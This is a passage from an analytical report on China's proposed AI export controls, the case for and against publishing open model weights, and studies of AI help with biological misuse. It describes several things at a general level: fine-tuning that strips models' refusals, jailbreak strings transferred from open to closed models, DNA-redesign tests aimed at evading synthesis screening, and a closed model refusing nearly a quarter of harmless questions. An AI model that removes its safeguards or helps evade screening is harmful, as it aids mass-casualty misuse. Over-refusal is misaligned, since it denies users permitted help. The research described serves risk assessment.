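- It has at least two trillion parameters.
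- Its capability is at a "global leading" level, which a note defines as a top-ten place in mainstream rankings.

ChinaTalk and Jincheng Tongda & Neal both read the three conditions as alternatives, so a model has to meet only one. If a model had to meet all three, the entry would cover no released Chinese model. ChinaTalk, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the most compute used to train any of these models was about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP as of 20 October, a fifth of the threshold.

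Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B shows how a very large model can stay below the compute threshold. Its name indicates 2.4 trillion parameters in total and 95 billion active ones. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the amount it reported for Qwen3, the six-operations rule gives:

6 × 95 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Alibaba would have needed about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. The model still falls under the entry because of its total parameter count, as do Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and Qwen 3.8 Max. ChinaTalk counts only these four Chinese models above two trillion parameters since mid-2024, but expects the next releases from several other companies to exceed that size too. It also notes that developers choose the number of parameters and could stay just below the threshold.

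The ranking condition is the broadest and vaguest. The note mentions overall performance, specialised abilities, volume of use, safety performance and training efficiency, and the ministries have not chosen a ranking body. ChinaTalk concludes that a top-ten place on any of these measures could be enough. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, which matched the preview of Mistral Large 4 on a cyber index, meets neither size condition, so it would be covered only if some ranking placed it in the world's top ten.

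Other AI entries depend on training data. The ministries would ban exports of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and restrict exports of those trained on the less sensitive "important data". The restriction would not apply if important data make up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data and the developer meets several conditions, including that the model does not reproduce the important data in its answers. If the ministries measure the share in tokens, a model trained on 36 trillion tokens could include up to 36 billion tokens of important data.

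### Whether publishing weights is an export

The commerce ministry's replies to journalists, which the technology site ITHome reprinted in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), list open-sourcing among the kinds of technology export that would get an automatic licence. The ministry therefore regards publication as an export. A company would file a notice and could then usually go ahead at once. The controls would not cover technology that is already public.

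The treatment of a restricted model therefore depends on how it reaches people abroad.

| Route abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Foreign customers use the model through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| A lightweight version runs on the customer's own device | Outside the controls |
| The developer runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| The developer delivers the weights to one foreign customer | Ordinary licence |
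| The developer publishes the weights for everyone | Automatic licence |
| Someone downloads weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

A company would need an ordinary licence to send a large model's weights to a single foreign hospital, but only an automatic one to offer them to the whole world. After publishing them, it could send them to the hospital without any licence. The ministry justifies the easier treatment of a developer's own foreign cloud by saying the risk there is fairly controllable. That reasoning is sound, but it would count against publishing the weights, because the developer has no control over them afterwards.

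An automatic licence would presumably not help a company that wanted to open-source a banned technology, since no licence would be available for it. Analysts are unsure how automatic the licence would be for restricted technologies. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute said in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) that the practical meaning of immediate clearance was still unclear.

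The temporary registration rules apply when a company transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control, and in any other case the ministry specifies. They do not mention open-sourcing by name, but an open-source licence gives everyone, including people abroad, permission to use the weights, so it plausibly counts as licensing for use abroad. The registration form also has a space for exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk suspects is meant for open releases.

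Companies seem to have read the rules the same way. A social media account run by China's state broadcaster reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Everything from registration to release took six days at most. That would have left officials very little time to check, though the companies may have tested their models thoroughly beforehand.

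### After the consultation

The ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue in the weeks after the consultation closed. On 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal. Registration therefore continues. In late November another law firm, Akin, noted in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) that companies still did not know exactly which technologies and activities it covered.

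Developers have continued to release open models. By 21 November, Moonshot had released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Gu calls the largest open model in the world. K3.1 Pro must also be above the proposed threshold, since Kimi K3 already exceeds two trillion parameters. The People's Daily presented the release as an achievement five weeks after the ministries proposed controls on models of that size.

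One release does not show how the final rules will work. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for public technology gives companies a reason to publish large models before the catalogue takes effect, so a burst of releases in late 2026 could be a reaction to the draft. Still, Beijing could have informally discouraged Moonshot if it had wanted large models to stay private, and the party's newspaper celebrated the release, which it is unlikely to have done if officials opposed it.

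### Technological advantage or misuse

Much of the draft looks like an effort to protect Chinese technology from competitors. In recent years the ministries have used the catalogue mainly for industries that China dominates, such as rare earths, magnets and battery materials. The AI entries, which include chip designs and computing clusters, came with others on solar power. Analysts in the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) justified the revision partly as a way to keep core technologies from leaving China.

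The rule on foreign ownership supports this reading. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, but Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. According to ChinaTalk, a similar sale would now need an export licence. The licence requirement helps keep valuable companies in Chinese hands, but has little to do with criminals who download models.

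The commerce ministry also promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. This suits the aim of keeping a technological lead better than the aim of preventing misuse, because a model that can help someone attack a power grid remains dangerous after a better one appears. The ranking condition suits misuse prevention even less, since a model could become restricted by placing in the top ten for safety.

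The automatic licence for open-sourcing is compatible with this reading, even though it lets a company give its weights to foreign competitors. The training data and code usually stay private, and the draft would still restrict the transfer of unpublished training methods. China can therefore promote use of its models while making it harder for others to copy how it built them.

Some entries do address misuse. One would ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious code and adapts it to avoid detection, if it meets certain thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Another would require a licence for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, which defenders also need. The ministry's spokesperson said such tools could endanger national security and "the shared security of humanity" if non-state actors acquired them, according to the Global Times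 article *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*.

This concern predates the draft, so the ministry's explanation need not be read as a pretext. In February 2026 a Tsinghua University centre discussed misuse by non-state actors with the Brookings Institution and with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation. It followed the talks with a collection of essays on the subject, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026).

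But the entries would do little about misuse of open-weight models. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies to consider a technology's intended use as well as its abilities when they classify it. A tool built to produce malware would clearly be a candidate for the ban, but a general coding model that an attacker could use to write malware might not be, and most prominent open models are general-purpose. Export controls also do nothing about attackers inside China.

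Biological misuse receives even less attention in the AI entries. Greenberg Traurig's *China’s Proposed Biopharma And AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) explains that the draft would ban exports of certain techniques for modifying pathogens, including some that give them new functions. The ban on these laboratory techniques could keep dangerous expertise from spreading, but it does not address whether a language model could explain something similar. The commerce ministry's explanation of the AI entries gives malicious code as its example and does not mention biological or chemical weapons, although TC260 had named both two years earlier.

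Officials may see no need to choose between the two motives, since ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping described protecting intellectual property as a matter of national security. On the evidence so far, the conditions for large models mostly protect technology, while the cyber entries do address misuse, but narrowly. Neither set of rules requires a developer to show that a model is safe to publish.

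### What remains of the open-model strategy

If the ministries adopt the draft unchanged, China's open-model strategy will change little. Smaller models outside the rankings would need no licence under the entry on large models, larger ones would receive licences automatically, and weights already in circulation would be unaffected. The ministry also promises extra help with exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which fits the aim of gaining influence in developing countries.

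The main problem for developers is uncertainty. Colville said the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and global cloud providers. This matters most before a release, when a developer may want to give cloud companies the weights early so they can offer the model on its first day. Once the weights are published, cloud companies can download them like anyone else.

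The automatic licence is also a concession, and the ministry could later narrow it. If it did, foreign companies that build on Qwen or DeepSeek would keep the versions they already had but could lose access to later ones. Beijing has so far offered open models as a way for other countries to avoid depending on a foreign supplier in this way.

Unlike the American review, the registration system appears to cover open releases in advance, which is relevant to misuse. The EU also learns of large models early, through its notification rule, but the Chinese notice goes to a trade ministry. According to etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), the main information a company has to register is the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected value. For a free download, the recipient could be anyone, the destination anywhere and the use anything, and the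 expected value would be zero.

The ministry could add a question about the results of cyber, chemical and biological tests, including tests on a version of the model trained to stop refusing requests, and pass the answers to the Cyberspace Administration. That would make the assessment TC260 recommends part of the release process. The few models with alarming results would no longer be cleared immediately, and Beijing has not yet indicated that it would hold back a leading Chinese model for that reason.

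## The case for open release and the case for withholding dangerous weights

In the United States, the EU and China, the company that trained a model still mostly decides whether to publish its weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists Anthropic and OpenAI as favouring closed frontier models, and Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face as favouring open ones. But OpenAI has published some weights, and Meta keeps its most advanced model closed. The serious dispute is about what must be shown, and by whom, before the release of weights for a model that could help someone cause mass harm.

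### The case for openness

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argues for wide access on the grounds that safety comes from a balance of power. If only one person had a superhuman AI lawyer, he says, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, one person with a superhuman cyber system could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, the owners of computer systems would use it to find and fix their own flaws. On this view, the most dangerous thing a lab can do is train a powerful model and keep it for itself.

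After an OpenAI model hacked it, Hugging Face said in July 2026 that it had defended itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Defenders also benefit from being able to modify a model. Thinking Machines, an American start-up that publishes open models, points out in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that the winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency, had fine-tuned a model to find and repair software vulnerabilities.

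Open weights also let outsiders check what a developer claims. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that testers can attack an open model with the same tools a real attacker would use, and that some research into how models work internally needs parameters that an API does not expose. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Thinking Machines argues that researchers know how shallow refusal training is only because they could study open weights directly. Much of the evidence that critics use against open models therefore depends on earlier open releases.

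The other arguments are about control. Thinking Machines believes that the people who do a job know best what AI should do in it, and should be able to adapt models themselves. Tse and colleagues mention speakers of less common languages, whom commercial developers may neglect. Independence from foreign suppliers appeals to governments for strategic reasons, and to any organisation that would struggle if it lost a service overnight. Zuckerberg wants American open models to lead, but he opposes restricting foreign ones because restrictions would leave people with worse AI and concentrate control of it.

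However, open weights do not automatically spread power. A critic quoted by Chan and Ortutay (2026) supports shared access to open-source AI to protect voting systems and benefits infrastructure, but argues that only Meta would gain if everyone used systems Meta designed. He wants support for open models that does not depend on one company's interests.

Zuckerberg's argument also fits cyber misuse better than biological misuse. A model that finds a software flaw can often help fix it within hours, but giving everyone access to expert virology advice does not make them immune. He treats biological risk separately, observing that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a significant problem. He wants governments to control dangerous materials and approve new cures faster, and he would adjust the strategy if harmful examples began to emerge. That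 plan is workable for a hosted model, but with open weights the first harmful example might come from a model that nobody can withdraw.

### From serious help to a burden of proof

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, gave an early and careful statement of the case for withholding. They accepted that open-sourcing had so far brought large net benefits to most software and AI development, and that the models of 2023 arguably lacked the most dangerous abilities. But they expected some later models to be too risky to publish, at least at first. The argument runs as follows:

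1. The model gives serious help towards mass harm, such as a biological weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure.
2. Publishing the weights removes every safeguard that depends on controlling access, and attackers can train away refusals or add new abilities.
3. Nobody can undo the publication.
4. The developer should therefore have to show that the model is acceptably safe before publishing it. Critics should not have to show afterwards that it is dangerous.

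The first step excludes most models, because most give no such help. In 2023, the claim that some would was still a prediction. By July 2026, even Thinking Machines, which wants more open models, was citing Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits without human guidance. Thinking Machines concluded that publishing weights indiscriminately is not safe.

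Tse and colleagues add to the second step that one professional team can strip the safeguards out of a very large model and post the result. Anyone able to run the model can then use that version, including ordinary users who could not retrain it themselves.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, agree that developers cannot recall published weights. But they accept that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk, as Tse and colleagues note. So the first three steps do not settle the matter, and the fourth involves judging which mistake is worse.

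The best reason for the fourth step is that a developer that withholds a harmless model can still publish it next year, having lost a year of benefits, but a developer that publishes a dangerous model can't take it back. The best reason against it is that nobody can prove a general-purpose model has no dangerous use, so a strict burden of proof would block every release. The requirement is therefore fair to developers only if it is a set of tests that a safe model could pass.

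Tse and colleagues propose a lower danger threshold for open models than for closed ones. They would also judge each release against what society can absorb, which depends on factors such as DNA synthesis screening and the security of computer systems. A model that is too dangerous to publish one year could therefore be acceptable two years later, as Seger and colleagues also expected. Others want stricter conditions only as capability rises. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release based on demonstrated safety, and CFG, a European think tank, suggests that some future weights might go only to verified users.

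Seger and colleagues also argue that society can get many of the benefits of openness in less risky ways. Developers can give auditors privileged access, let vetted researchers fine-tune a hosted model, or pay the public to report failures. But a developer may choose a friendly auditor, and when OpenAI ran a trial of paid reporting for ChatGPT, the more than 1,500 submissions appeared to contain little that its own testers had not already found. More fundamentally, these methods can replace some of the scrutiny and research that open weights allow, but they do not make users independent of the developer, so a hospital that relies on a hosted model could still lose its AI service.

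### What six months of waiting is worth

The case for withholding is often a case for delay, and a hypothetical example shows when delay is worthwhile. Suppose a developer has finished a model and believes there is a 5 per cent chance that it has a hidden danger. If the weights of a dangerous model became public, the net harm would be $50 billion. The developer could publish now, or host the model for six months and test it. If the danger exists, testing would have a 60 per cent chance of finding it, and the developer would keep the weights private if it were found. Open weights are worth $100 million a month more to society than hosted access, so the delay costs $600 million. For simplicity, the example assumes that nobody misuses the hosted version.

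If the developer publishes now, the expected harm is:

5% × $50 billion = $2.5 billion

The chance that testing discovers a danger is 5% × 60% = 3 per cent. If the developer waits, a 2 per cent chance remains that it publishes a dangerous model without knowing, so the expected cost is:

2% × $50 billion + $0.6 billion = $1.6 billion

Waiting is better by $900 million, even though there is a 97 per cent chance that the tests will find nothing and the delay will look like a waste. But this result is sensitive to the assumptions. Each row below the first changes one assumption and keeps the others the same.

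| Assumption | Expected harm avoided by waiting | Cost of delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $1.5 billion | $0.6 billion | Wait |
| Testing finds 20 per cent of dangers | $0.5 billion | $0.6 billion | Publish now |
| A dangerous release would cost $10 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.6 billion | Publish now |
| A rival has a 70 per cent chance of causing the same harm anyway | $0.45 billion | $0.6 billion | Publish now |
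| Open weights are worth $300 million a month | $1.5 billion | $1.8 billion | Publish now |

Zuckerberg's argument against delay belongs in the last row. In Meta's statement, he calls even a two-month lead in AI incredibly valuable and warns that policies that slow American releases by a month could add significant risk to American leadership. Someone who believes this will see a six-month delay as a serious loss. He accepts that taking more time may lead to safer solutions when American labs are further ahead.

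The second row matters most in practice because the developer can act on it. Six months of ordinary use on a monitored service might reveal very little about what an attacker could do with the weights. The developer would learn more by having evaluators fine-tune the model for misuse. Seger and colleagues also suggest that if the developer has to add many safeguards during a staged release, people will probably misuse the open version, because they can remove those safeguards.

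Waiting can also help when the tests miss a danger, because it gives defenders six months to prepare. Suppose testing finds only 20 per cent of dangers, but the preparation cuts the harm from the rest by a tenth. The expected cost of waiting is then 4% × $45 billion + $0.6 billion = $2.4 billion, slightly less than the $2.5 billion from publishing now. This calculation holds only if the developer would withhold the weights when the tests found a danger. Seger and colleagues note that the developer can also lose customers to competitors while it waits, unless regulation makes everyone wait.

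### Objections and replies

Defenders of open release often reply that dangerous information is already public, which is a good reply when it is true. Seger and colleagues borrow a test from earlier work by Shevlane and Dafoe, who ask whether an attacker would have got the same knowledge without the publication. But the test also covers whether the attacker can absorb and apply that knowledge. A model may help with this in ways a textbook cannot, by answering follow-up questions and noticing the user's mistakes.

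The same test shows why lessons from ordinary software may not apply to AI models. Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders more than attackers, because attackers would probably have found it anyway, the fix is usually complete, and automatic updates deliver it. Flaws in AI models are harder to fix, and someone who wants a model's dangerous abilities has reason to refuse the update. Seger and colleagues conclude that open release of highly capable models will probably favour attackers, but they call this tentative and expect it to vary from model to model.

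Another objection is that a rival will publish something similar anyway. Withholding a model achieves little if people can already download a comparable one, and Thinking Machines relied on this reasoning when it released its Inkling models. A prediction that a rival will release one is a weaker reason to publish. In the example above, waiting is still the better choice unless the chance that a rival causes the same harm is above 60 per cent. If the rival is six months behind, defenders could use those six months. And if several developers each publish because they expect the others to, their prediction comes true only because they all believed it. The small increases in risk from successive releases also add up, which is a familiar weakness of judging each model by its marginal risk.

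One objection to withholding weights is that closed models are not secure either. Meta originally gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone leaked them within about a week. Seger and colleagues expected such leaks to be frequent. Closed models are also vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round their safeguards. Researchers used the open models Vicuna and Llama 2 to generate strings of characters that also broke the safeguards of GPT-4, Bard and Claude. This supports the objection, but it also shows that an open release can make closed models less safe.

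The host of a closed model can at least respond to a jailbreak once it knows of one. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes a case in which researchers removed a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning API, but notes that this is far cheaper, and irreversible, when the weights are public. The risk of theft is mainly a reason for better security. If a developer cannot protect its weights, withholding them only delays the danger, and the value of the delay depends on how defenders use it.

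The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can measure when a model becomes too dangerous to release openly. Thinking Machines admits it has not worked out what evidence should justify moving from one stage of release to the next, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. Tse and colleagues recommend a holistic judgement, which leaves a developer a lot of room to reach the answer it wants. Companies with closed models could also exploit a vague threshold to portray open competitors as too dangerous.

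Some cases are clear even though the line between them is blurred. If a model performs poorly on weapons and hacking tasks even after skilled evaluators have trained it to do them, publishing it is probably fine. Only models near the frontier pose a difficult choice, which depends on whether a needless delay or an irreversible release is the worse mistake. When the harm could be mass casualties, the irreversible release is worse, and the developer should wait for better evidence. That argument is much weaker for cyber misuse that defenders can contain and repair.

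### What developers promise before publishing

Meta sets out its conditions for deploying a model in the second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. It tests the model before adding safeguards and rates the risk as critical, high, or moderate or lower. A high rating means deployment could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. Meta's scenarios include a small group with little skill making a known biological or chemical weapon, and a model that finds and exploits software flaws that would take an expert team a month to find. Meta promises to deploy a model rated high or critical only if tested safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower. It says these standards apply to open, controlled-API and closed deployments.

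This is a strong promise for open weights if Meta counts only safeguards that survive fine-tuning. The framework's baseline is also fairly strict because it excludes existing general-purpose AI models, as the baseline in California's SB 53 does.

A less reassuring example is its criterion for BioTIER, a test of whether a model refuses requests that could help with biological weapons. Meta would accept safe responses or refusals at least 80 per cent of the time, and at least 40 per cent under typical adversarial attacks. A model could therefore give unsafe answers in 60 per cent of cases under attack and still meet the criterion, and refusal rates are in any case very weak evidence that an open-weight model is safe. Meta calls the thresholds illustrative and says it may raise them where the risk is greater.

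Meta promises to update its published safety report if it opens a previously closed model and this materially changes its risk assessment. That promise became relevant in August 2026, when Meta said it planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, according to Fortune (2026). Zuckerberg announced that month that Meta's independent directors would get the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. This is better than leaving the decision to executives, though he acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled.

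Thinking Machines has published fewer rules but more about what it did. Before releasing Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small in July 2026, it tested the models for weapons and hacking abilities, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. Those versions performed about as well on dangerous tasks as existing open models. This is the right kind of test, but it measures only marginal risk, the risk added beyond that of models already available. The company says its approach will have to change as its models near the frontier, and it plans to publish conditions under which it would stop.

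Thinking Machines withheld the weights of Inkling-Small while it tested the model. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company previewed the model in mid-July and promised to release the weights once testing was complete. The company had released them by the end of the month. Outsiders had less information. In *Inkling* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison found the document describing the larger model much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs.

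Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI also assessed how well they resisted tampering, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

The clearest condition for open release comes from a framework by Tse and colleagues, which Z.AI helped to write. It sorts models into three zones. Developers may publish a green model in full, but only if the risk would be acceptable even after other people removed its safeguards or trained it for misuse. They stage or restrict the release of a yellow model and suspend the release of a red one. The framework's example of a staged release is Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested it first, then Z.AI gave wider access through an API, and it published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues do not say what finding would have kept the weights private,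 and the framework is advice that Z.AI could choose not to follow.

All of these conditions are voluntary in that the developer writes them, runs or commissions the tests, and decides whether the model has passed. The two sides disagree on four questions that determine whether this is good enough: how much a release adds to what attackers can already do, how long open models trail closed ones, whether safeguards in the weights can last, and whether anyone can hold a developer or a later modifier to account for harm.

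## What open models add to chemical and biological misuse

The largest laboratory trial of whether AI helps beginners with risky biology measured what people managed to do, whereas most evaluations of open models measure only what the models can answer. That makes the trial the best place to start, even though it did not include an open-weight model.

### Beginners in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. From June to August 2025, the participants worked through tasks that together model how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used is a common research tool and does not cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.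 Nobody taught the participants the methods or told them which materials to use, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models (5.2 per cent) and five without them (6.6 per cent) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

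Other results slightly favour the models. Of the participants who had access to them, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that a model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a modest reduction in success to a success rate more than two and a half times as high. Hong and colleagues added this analysis because so few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the measure they had registered in advance.

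The trial does not prove that the models were safe. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group to finish, but only 6.6 per cent did. If the models had doubled the odds of finishing, the rate would have risen to about 12.4 per cent, and nearly twice as many beginners would have ended up with the skills. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size.

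The result may not hold for later models. Participants struggled to assemble DNA partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents, and Hong and colleagues note that newer tools specialised in biology make fewer such errors. Users may also get better at using models, as 40 per cent of the group with models never uploaded a picture. However, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. The trial also supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

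The group with models used closed ones from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. Someone running an equally capable open model at home would be in a similar position, since no outside filter would check the answers. A reasonable guess is that such a model would have given beginners modest help on average.

### Writing a plan and carrying it out

Studies that test only computer-based tasks find much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners on eight sets of biosecurity-related problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest set. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Nearly 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

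The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI also reports that beginners can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, so the evidence from laboratories is mixed.

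A model can quadruple the quality of a plan and still do little to help someone carry it out in the lab. The computer studies are the better guide if planning stops most would-be attackers, while Hong and colleagues' trial is more useful if the main obstacle is a lack of practical skill. The main obstacle probably varies with the attacker, since a trained biologist who lacks one piece of specialist knowledge could use a better plan straight away, but none of these studies tested that case.

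### The attacker's version of gpt-oss

An attacker can also train an open model further. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, its researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to build the version such an attacker would want (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and millions of dollars of computing power but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

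They first rewarded gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, for answering unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and its general ability held up. They then trained it on biology problems and on using a web browser for research, and kept the resulting weights private.

OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give beginners meaningful help, beyond what they already have, in creating known biological threats. It had judged its closed model o3 to be below that level. The attacker's version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four in-house biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

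The attacker's version of gpt-oss was generally stronger than the open models already available, but Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same hostile training, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from them. When they compared gpt-oss as released, without a browser, another open model already scored at or near its level on most tests.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the attacker's version did not reach the High threshold. Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights. OpenAI was judging its own model against its own threshold, but the method is sound. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include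 malicious fine-tuning.

The result reflects what OpenAI could get the model to do in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and acknowledge that they may have missed some of the model's abilities. The weights will still be available to attackers with better data and tools.

### A small addition to a high score

OpenAI based its decision on two findings, that the model added little to what open models could already do and that its ability was below a fixed level. A later model could add little to existing open models and still exceed that level. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could reach dangerous levels even if no single release is a large step.

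Scores from 2026 show that the two measures can differ widely. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with 12 other open-weight models on SecureBio's tests. Most of the questions are about laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong.

| Test | Human expert reference | Beam | Best of the 13 open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
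| Advanced research problems | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology, text questions only | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human pathogens of biosecurity concern | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |

If the next open model scored 57 per cent on the virology test, its developer could fairly say that it adds almost nothing, because it would beat the best existing open model by only 0.6 points. It would still beat the human experts by about 36 points.

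These scores do not mean that the models are better virologists than the experts. In some of the tests, people answered questions matched to their fields. The questions also exclude work with physical samples, and Hong and colleagues found a wide gap between such knowledge and success in the laboratory. The models ran at their recommended settings, so the scores leave out whatever hostile training would add. But open models can clearly give enough advice on laboratory methods that ignorance of those methods would no longer hold back someone who could follow written advice.

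Reflection AI rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which it defines as no material change compared with similar open-weight models. The rating therefore covers only the risk Beam adds to what those models already pose.

Another of Reflection AI's tests concerned DNA synthesis screening, the most important safeguard outside the model. The company asked models to redesign ten DNA sequences so that screening software would miss them but the original could still be recovered. Kimi K3 did best, with an average score of 46.2 per cent, and Beam scored 27.9 per cent. Nobody ordered any DNA, other AI models graded the results, and commercial suppliers may use better software than the test did. Still, it would be unwise to assume that screening will keep working as well as it does now without improvement.

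### Twenty people and one high score

Reflection AI also ran a trial in which ten participants with no scientific degree used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a known pandemic virus, and an expert marked the plans. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, and without that person the Kimi K3 average would have been about 1.1.

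Reflection AI acknowledges that the study was small and its results were not statistically significant, but concludes that neither model gives beginners material help. The study can't support that conclusion because it had no group without AI. At most, it shows that Beam was no more helpful than Kimi K3 in this sample.

The one high score also deserves close examination, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft recommends for the best performers. That participant may have been lucky, unusually able or unusually good at using the model. A study with a few hundred people and a control group could distinguish between these explanations.

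### What refusals are worth

Open models answer dangerous biology questions much more often than the best closed ones do. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 398 questions that a model should refuse and 144 that it should answer. Among the models the paper classes as open-weight, DeepSeek-V3.1 refused the fewest dangerous questions (5.6 per cent) and gpt-oss-120b refused the most (47.1 per cent). Mistral's models, including Large 3, refused about a tenth. The closed Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4 per cent, but it also refused nearly a quarter of the harmless questions.

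Reflection AI used the same questions but different AI models as graders, and gpt-oss-120b scored 61.3 per cent instead of 47.1, so scores from the two studies should not be ranked together. In Reflection AI's version, Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1 per cent of the questions, Beam refused 64.6 per cent, and every model other than these two and gpt-oss-120b refused 35.9 per cent or less. Muse Glimmer was slightly below the 80 per cent that Meta's framework gives as an illustrative criterion, though Meta may grade answers differently.

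These rates would not apply to a copy that someone had trained to comply, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. In a July 2026 assessment, CAISI found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models. But according to NIST's summary, people who host such a model themselves can still get around its safeguards.

A careful developer also can't do much alone to prevent misuse, because anyone refused by one model can ask another. Marshall and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 by itself answered 379 of the 398 dangerous questions, and that adding five more models raised the total only to 388. However, they did not check the answers for accuracy, which greatly affects how useful the answers are. Permissiveness that was nearly harmless in a weak model becomes a problem as models improve.

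Safeguards on hosted models can get stronger or weaker within weeks. When Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro a few weeks after their first run, its refusal rate had risen from 45.5 to 73.5 per cent, with little loss on harmless questions. GPT-5.5's refusal rate had fallen by 15 percentage points over a similar period.

### Thin evidence on chemistry

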